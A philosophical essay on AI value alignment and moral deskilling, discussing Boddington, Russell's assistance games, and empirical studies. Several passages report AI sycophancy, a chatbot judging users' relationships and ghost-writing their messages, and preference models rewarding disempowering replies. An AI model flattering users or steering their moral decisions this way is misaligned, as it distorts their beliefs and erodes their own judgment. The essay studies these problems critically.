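Accuracy, mercy and independence are all values within one legal system, and individuals and cultures also rank values differently. The term "plurality of values" covers both facts in this literature. Boddington complains in The Philosophers' Magazine that people in AI ethics assume that ethics applies to everyone equally, and then add that everyone has their own values and a code must respect them all. She calls the result an "often weird amalgam", although she allows that somebody may find a way to make it work.

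Boddington's 2017 book uses an objection from the philosopher Bernard Williams to show why a common version of moral relativism fails. Its proponents say that all value judgments make sense only within a particular society, and conclude that nobody should judge other societies. But that conclusion is itself a value judgment, and they offer it as true for everyone. Williams called this a "mid-air" position because there is no society from which the relativist could be speaking.

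Boddington adds that this relativism assumes that everyone in a society agrees, and that in practice it tends to support whoever is in charge. If a government used AI to watch its whole population and perfect its brainwashing, a relativist could only say "each to their own".

Human rights are the usual alternative, but Boddington asks which charter a code should follow. The European Union's charter declares human dignity inviolable. The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam says that true religion enhances dignity, which implies that some people have more of it than others. A code that required AI to respect dignity could therefore win support from people who disagree about whether everyone has it equally. She thinks rights can still be a foundation for a code, as long as nobody assumes that the whole world already accepts them.

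She finds the same problem in the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, which funded her own project, organised a conference in California in January 2017 at which researchers and others debated a list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them approved. She told Lofthouse that the result was "very vague and aspirational". Her book goes through the list and shows how much disagreement the wording can hide:

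- Principle 11 wants AI to be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Some cultures reject some of those rights, and Boddington remarks that people who remove inconsistencies from computer programs all day might have noticed.
- Principle 16 says that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. This could mean that some human makes the choice, or that everyone affected has a say.
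- Principle 23 reserves superintelligence for "widely shared ethical ideals". A large minority can share an ideal widely, and a majority's ideals can do terrible harm to a minority.

Principle 8 requires any AI system involved in a judicial decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can check. Boddington replies that courts have their own ideals of fair procedure, which AI must strengthen and not weaken. A computer that replaced the jury could satisfy the principle if an expert checked its reasoning, even though no ordinary citizen took part in the verdict.

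These criticisms are a little hard on a document that its organisers meant as a start to discussion, as she acknowledges. But her suggestions are practical. She wanted the document to include minority opinions alongside the agreed list, and to phrase some of the principles as questions. She also thinks values are easier to settle for a particular use in a particular place, such as a robot in a care home. That is good advice for such a robot, but it helps less with a general-purpose chatbot used in dozens of countries.

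### Values that may be mistaken

Boddington doubts that the present is the peak of morality, so in her view even a code that everyone accepted could be wrong. People today readily disapprove of those who thought women incapable of voting or would hang a man for stealing a sheep, and later generations may see today's morals the same way.

In her 2017 book, Boddington also warns against assuming that change is improvement. She notes that today's concern to keep sexism out of AI resulted from long social and technological change. She says that if engineers had developed AI in a society with different rules for men and women, its funding councils might have prioritised building enough robot wives for every man to practise polygamy. People who forget that their values took effort to win may fail to notice when they start to lose them.

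The argument fits Boddington's rejection of relativism, because it assumes that some moral views are better than others. Otherwise nobody could be below the peak of morality. But it also makes alignment harder, because a machine that faithfully followed present-day values would preserve the mistakes in them.

### Russell's machines and the trouble with preferences

Stuart Russell's proposal seems to meet part of this worry, because his machines never treat their current estimate of human preferences as final. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell models this as an "assistance game" between a person and a robot. Both do well only if the person's preferences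 are satisfied, but only the person knows what those are. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to a range of possible preferences, then revises them as it observes the person. It has reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want.

Boddington's first objection, which she illustrated with the unwanted doughnut, is that behaviour is poor evidence of motive. Russell's answer, in BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, is that a machine must infer what people want from what they do, while allowing for their weaknesses. If a chess player blunders, the machine should not conclude that she wanted to lose. He added on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that behaviour includes speech and everything people have written, so the machine can also learn from someone who says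 she is trying to give up doughnuts.

An invented example shows how much a machine could learn under Russell's approach. The machine starts with equal probabilities that a woman wants a doughnut, all things considered, and that she would prefer to resist. Its model says that people who want one take it 90% of the time, and people who would prefer to resist take it 60% of the time. When she takes it, the probability that she really wants it rises only from 50% to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75), so the machine treats her choice as evidence but not as proof. But the calculation requires knowing in advance how often people take a doughnut they would prefer to resist, and Russell admits that people are "mostly in the dark" about how humans actually make decisions.

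Boddington's second objection is that people have preferences about their preferences. The woman wants the doughnut and also wants not to want it, and it is unclear which wish should count as the higher one. Russell raises a similar difficulty when he asks whether the machine should serve the self that lives through an experience or the self that remembers it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes these two selves, which can disagree about whether the experience was worth having. Researchers have extended Russell's model to people who don't know their own preferences, but a person who wants two incompatible things may have no single preference for the machine to discover.

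*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a formal argument. Goodman (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which someone finds neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier than the other. Adding cream improves the pie, yet she may still have no preference between it and the sorbet. No set of numbers can represent this, because if the pie and sorbet had equal scores, adding cream would put the pie ahead. Chang calls such options "on a par". Goodman concludes that a machine cannot always capture human values in a single score, and that people have to commit themselves to one option.

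If this is right, a more accurate court and a more independent one might be on a par, and a small gain in accuracy would not settle the choice between them. A defender of Russell could reply that a deferential machine would ask which to choose. It would be right to ask, but it would be asking for a decision that nobody had yet made, whereas Russell's model treats the answer as an existing fact about the person that the machine has to discover.

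Boddington's deepest objection is that value may not come from preference. The uncertainty of Russell's machine doesn't answer this objection, because the machine is uncertain only about what people prefer. Russell himself asks whether machines should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. If they should, it is hard to explain why without some standard besides preference. Boddington doesn't tell Warburton where else value comes from.

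Boddington and Russell are closer on changing preferences than their disagreement suggests. Russell warns that machines might satisfy people by altering what they want, and cites social media algorithms that make users more predictable to win more clicks. He lists this as an unsolved problem, along with how a machine should act when it affects many people who want different things.

Recent research shows how hard it is to represent many people at once. In a 2025 study summarised in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Zhang and colleagues surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied far more than language models' answers. In work on *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset of people's values, researchers trained models to match the average values of particular countries. The models moved closer to those countries'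 values in both automated tests and human ratings, but the training could also erase what made each country distinctive.

*PLURAL* acknowledges that people within a country disagree, and that a model that represents a culture faithfully may behave in morally undesirable ways. Boddington made both points against relativism in 2017. The dataset also records individual participants' values, so researchers can look beyond national averages, but they cannot use it to determine when a model ought to follow a culture and when it ought to resist.

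Developers can handle such disagreement by having a model present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or answer in the same proportions as the population would. None of these methods would work for a criminal court, which has to convict or acquit. Another method, Collective Constitutional AI, comes closer to a jury because members of the public deliberate about the principles a model should follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. But the participants write general principles in advance, while jurors hear one defendant's case and can refuse to convict when applying the general rule would be unjust.

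## Machines that make or advise on moral decisions: does relying on them weaken judgment?

In her Aeon essay, Boddington worries that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the ability to do it themselves. A juror who refuses to convict, for example, has to see for herself that applying the law would be unjust in this case. The risk of losing that ability depends on what people ask the machine to do.

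Suppose a woman has to decide whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. A machine could make the decision and book the room. It could tell her to move him, and she could do so without further thought. Or it could help her think, perhaps by pointing out that she hasn't asked him what he wants, and leave the decision to her.

### Deciding, advising and helping to think

Boddington opposes letting machines make moral decisions, and her 2017 book extends this objection to machines far more advanced than today's. Even if a machine had full moral agency, she argues, people who left moral judgments to it would still be handing their ethics over to someone else. She draws on the Nuremberg trials and the excuse "I was only following orders". But those orders were monstrous, and the trials showed that obedience does not excuse a wrong. That leaves open whether there is anything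 wrong with following good instructions.

The other part of Boddington's argument comes from Kant and from virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from the character of a good person. On both views, acting well means doing the right thing for the right reasons. A daughter deciding for her father could therefore make the best choice and still not have acted well, if she made it only because a machine told her to.

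Boddington takes a milder view of machines that give advice. In her 2020 paper, she compares an AI adviser to a friend. She suggests it is best to ask a friend who differs from you in some way, perhaps someone calmer or less timid. The advice helps if you weigh it, but following it blindly diminishes your moral agency and your chances of developing better judgment. There are also some friends nobody should consult about certain dilemmas. She is open to machines that help people think, though she adds that "It will all depend on how."

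The comparison with a friend gives a useful test, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever its users already believe is not different enough from them to be worth asking. But a friend doesn't advise millions of people at once, and an AI system that does could spread the uniform thinking that Boddington fears in medicine.

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would start from the user's own principles and apply them more consistently and with less bias than the user could. They argued that this would strengthen the user's autonomy. Such an advisor might well show a daughter that she is treating her father in a way she would condemn in her brother. But whether it strengthens her judgment or replaces it depends on what she does with the advice, and it is tempting to obey an advisor that is very consistent.

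### Is giving reasons the same as being answerable?

Boddington gave the simplest version of her argument from answerability when she spoke to Warburton in 2017. Nobody has to justify choosing coffee over tea, but someone who pushes another person down the stairs needs a good reason, such as believing there was a bomb. In her view, something is a moral matter partly because others can expect an explanation. She insists in The Philosophers' Magazine that they can also expect to be heard.

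In 2017 Boddington thought nobody was anywhere near building a machine with moral autonomy of this kind. Today's chatbots can give fluent reasons for almost any moral judgment and reply to objections. If answerability required only this, they would already have most of it.

But answerability also means owing the explanation to someone. If the father shows his daughter that she has misjudged him, she has to change her plan or tell him why she won't. If she has already moved him, she may have to apologise and bring him home. A chatbot can produce an apology and perhaps cancel the booking, but it has no relationship with him to repair.

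It is also unclear whether the reasons a chatbot gives are the ones that led to its answer. People's explanations are open to a similar doubt, since people also invent respectable reasons after the event. Boddington points out in The Philosophers' Magazine that even a complete list of the steps an AI took might be too complicated to help anyone understand.

Chatbots may differ from human advisers in how well they listen. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. A chatbot that gives up its view as soon as the user objects hasn't really considered the objection, because it would have given way to a bad one too.

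A chatbot's fluent reasons can still help the person who has to answer for a decision. If the daughter reads the arguments, rejects some and can defend the rest in her own words, she is better prepared to face her father. But if she can only repeat them, she has given him an explanation without answering for the decision herself.

### How judgment could erode

In the Aeon essay, a boy lets the family robot cut out his biscuits. His grandmother is disappointed, because she remembers the lopsided ones her own son made at that age. The boy keeps using the robot for such jobs and grows up clumsy with his hands. Boddington thinks something similar could happen to thinking, and in 2023 she told Warburton that tools like ChatGPT might make people lazy. The boy is worse off than an adult who gets out of practice, because he never learned the skill and has no way of knowing what he lacks.

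People can also stop noticing moral questions. According to the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, apps compete for attention and algorithms steer it, and this affects which ethical problems people notice.

Boddington's 2017 book gives the example of camel racing, where owners replaced child jockeys with robots. She suspects that the appeal of the technology persuaded them, rather than any recognition that using children was wrong. Anti-Slavery International remarked that robots seemed a complicated alternative to fair conditions for adult jockeys. Getting children off the camels was plainly good, but owners who did it because the robots appealed to them may have learned nothing that would stop them from mistreating their stable hands.

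People adapt to technology so quickly that such changes are hard to notice. In Aeon, Boddington gives the example of the washing machine, which automated laundry but also changed how people think about cleanliness and housework. A machine involved in moral decisions could change people's moral standards in the same way.

Boddington's fear of emotional manipulation extends to friendly machines. In 2017, while discussing a book by the technology writer John Havens, she told Warburton that a robot programmed to be nice might stop its user from maturing. Other people may or may not be nice back, and learning to deal with that is part of growing up.

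### The case for artificial moral agents

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, think these dangers call for caution but do not justify abandoning the project. They defend artificial moral agents, by which they mean machines that make ethical judgments and act on them in new situations without human input at the time. A kettle with a circuit breaker is safe but makes no such judgment. A self-driving car would be a simple artificial moral agent if it chose its path in an unavoidable crash by weighing the lives at stake. There would be no time to ask a human. Safer cars would face this choice less often but could not avoid it altogether.

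The car is a weaker counterexample to Boddington than it looks, because people can choose its rule in advance and defend it to a bereaved family afterwards. Another of their cases is harder for her. A care robot has to weigh the health of a patient who refuses his medicine against his right to choose. If the robot adapts its judgment to each patient, nobody has made that particular decision beforehand.

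Formosa and Ryan also reply to the charge that such machines cause moral deskilling, the loss of skill in moral judgment through lack of practice. They take the charge from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worries especially about care work because carers exercise important moral skills. They reply that one machine in a laboratory does not deskill anyone. Even if such machines became common, people could still practise in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and through literature and video games. If machines became better than people at moral decisions, they argue, it would be "morally perverse" to refuse to build them just so that people could keep making bad decisions themselves.

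Games are a poor substitute for caring for someone, because a player who neglects a virtual patient can start again and never has to explain herself to a relative. Relationships are a much better alternative, as long as people don't hand those over to machines too. Vallor and Boddington largely agree, and neither treats decline as inevitable. Vallor's 2015 paper has "upskilling" as well as "deskilling" in its title, and Boddington wants tools that enlarge moral agency. Boddington adds the question of who will still be able to explain a decision to the people it affects.

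Boddington also responds to the claim that machines might become better than people at morality. A chess program can show its skill by winning, but there is no agreed way to score morality. If a machine produced an account of people's true moral goals, she argues in her 2017 book, they would still have to check it using their own moral judgment. She asks whether anyone would accept that wife-beating was ethical because an app gave that answer. People who have stopped exercising moral judgment would be in a bad position to reject the answer, especially if the app had usually been right before.

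Yet Boddington noticed a tension in the same book. Some people hope AI will help humans make better moral decisions, and many want humans always to stay in control of AI. If people need AI to decide well, it becomes less obvious that they should have the last word.

An invented example shows how strong this pressure could become. Suppose a person gets 80% of yes-or-no moral questions right, her machine adviser gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26% of the questions. She will be right on 8% (0.8 × 0.1) and the adviser on 18% (0.2 × 0.9), so when they disagree she is right only about 31% of the time. If she cares only about correct answers and can't tell which disagreements she is likely to win, she should follow the adviser every time instead of weighing its advice.

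This means that Boddington cannot rest her case for human control on people being the better judges, but it doesn't defeat the case. The figures depend on somebody being able to mark the answers, and the adviser's record offers no protection if its owners later change the adviser, which was also a reason for keeping juries. She needs to base her case on the value of agency and answerability, and on the need for someone who can notice when the adviser has gone wrong.

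### Endoscopists and chatbot users

Whether people lose skills by relying on AI is partly a question of fact. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that spots polyps, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). When they used AI, the rate was 25.3%, higher than on the days without it but no better than before the tool was introduced.

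The centres also became busier in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out almost twice as many examinations. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The drop was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates. If those rates were partly luck, they would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

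Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to find a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI tools become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without them, though they did not measure these effects. If they are right, the doctors lost vigilance more than skill. That would bring the study closer to Boddington's subject, because paying attention on a patient's behalf is a moral duty as well as a technical task.

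A drop in the number of polyps doctors find would still fall well short of showing a loss of moral agency. A doctor who finds fewer may be as able as ever to notice that a patient is frightened, decide what to tell her and answer for a mistake. Not every lost skill matters, either. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre (2025), one expert said that some people would not care about lost skills if doctors found more cancer, while others would reply that an unsupervised, biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale. On the second view, people should worry most about losing the skills they need to catch the machine's errors, including moral judgment.

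Sharma and colleagues studied something closer to moral reliance. Their team, which included researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort users' beliefs, or that users were leaving value judgments or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. Even a problem that occurred once in 10,000 conversations would occur 10,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

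In some conversations Claude acted as a moral judge, calling people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users what to do about the relationship without helping them clarify their own values. In others, users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent them with little or no change. Some later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

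Users gave such conversations more approval than average when the potential for harm was moderate or severe. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during a chatbot's training. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply that was more likely to disempower the user. Developers who train on approval may therefore produce the kind of friend that Boddington advises against. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which is close to Boddington's suspicion about human nature.

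The study mostly measures potential harm, because the researchers saw single conversations and rarely knew what users did next. It also has no comparison with people who take their troubles to friends, who also call each other's partners toxic. Most importantly for Boddington's claim, it defines disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by what they can do. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing power. By their standard, people are empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values, so a cruel man who did both would count as fully empowered. Moral agency in Boddington's sense requires him to question his cruelty. The study is good evidence that some people hand moral judgments to a chatbot. To learn whether this makes them worse at judging, researchers would have to follow them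 over time and test how well they notice moral problems and explain their decisions without help.

### Tools that exercise judgment

Boddington's own proposals would use AI to inform people's judgment. One is to repair failures of communication, and her 2017 book describes a setting where this might work. Health care assistants on hospital wards often know useful things about patients, but their low status may keep them out of ward meetings. A system could collect their observations and pass them to the doctors. The staff would still make the judgments, although the system couldn't make a consultant take an assistant seriously.

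She also compares learning to live with AI to learning a craft, an analogy that Plato and Aristotle used for virtue. A skilled craftworker understands her tools, and what she makes with them is still fully her own work. Practice also makes her more patient and attentive, which better tools alone could not do. The 2017 book gives an example from surgery. In a 2016 trial at Oxford, a surgeon used a robot to remove a membrane a hundredth of a millimetre thick from a patient's retina. The robot eliminated the tremor of the surgeon's hand, but the surgeon controlled it throughout. A chatbot that asks someone what he is sorry for is more like this robot than one that writes his apology for him.

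The analogy has a difficulty that Boddington raised about virtue ethics in 2017. Aristotle expected people to acquire virtues by habit, in a stable society, from older and wiser people. A carpenter can spend decades with the same kinds of tools, but chatbots change every few months and nobody has a lifetime's experience of them. The habits worth teaching are therefore probably those that carry over from one system to the next, such as forming a view before asking for advice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that medicine might try something similar with "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer.

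Such habits make her phrase about aligning humans with human values more concrete. She means that people should do "moral work on ourselves", with help from philosophy, psychology, theology and people who know the technology in detail. In The Philosophers' Magazine she argues that debating the ethics of AI is a large part of the remedy, because it exercises the thought and relationships that people are afraid of losing. She told Warburton in 2023 that disagreement is really important in ethics, so an adviser that ended every moral argument would take away some of the practice people need. The daughter may find it useful to argue about the care home with a chatbot or her brother, but she still has to talk to her father.
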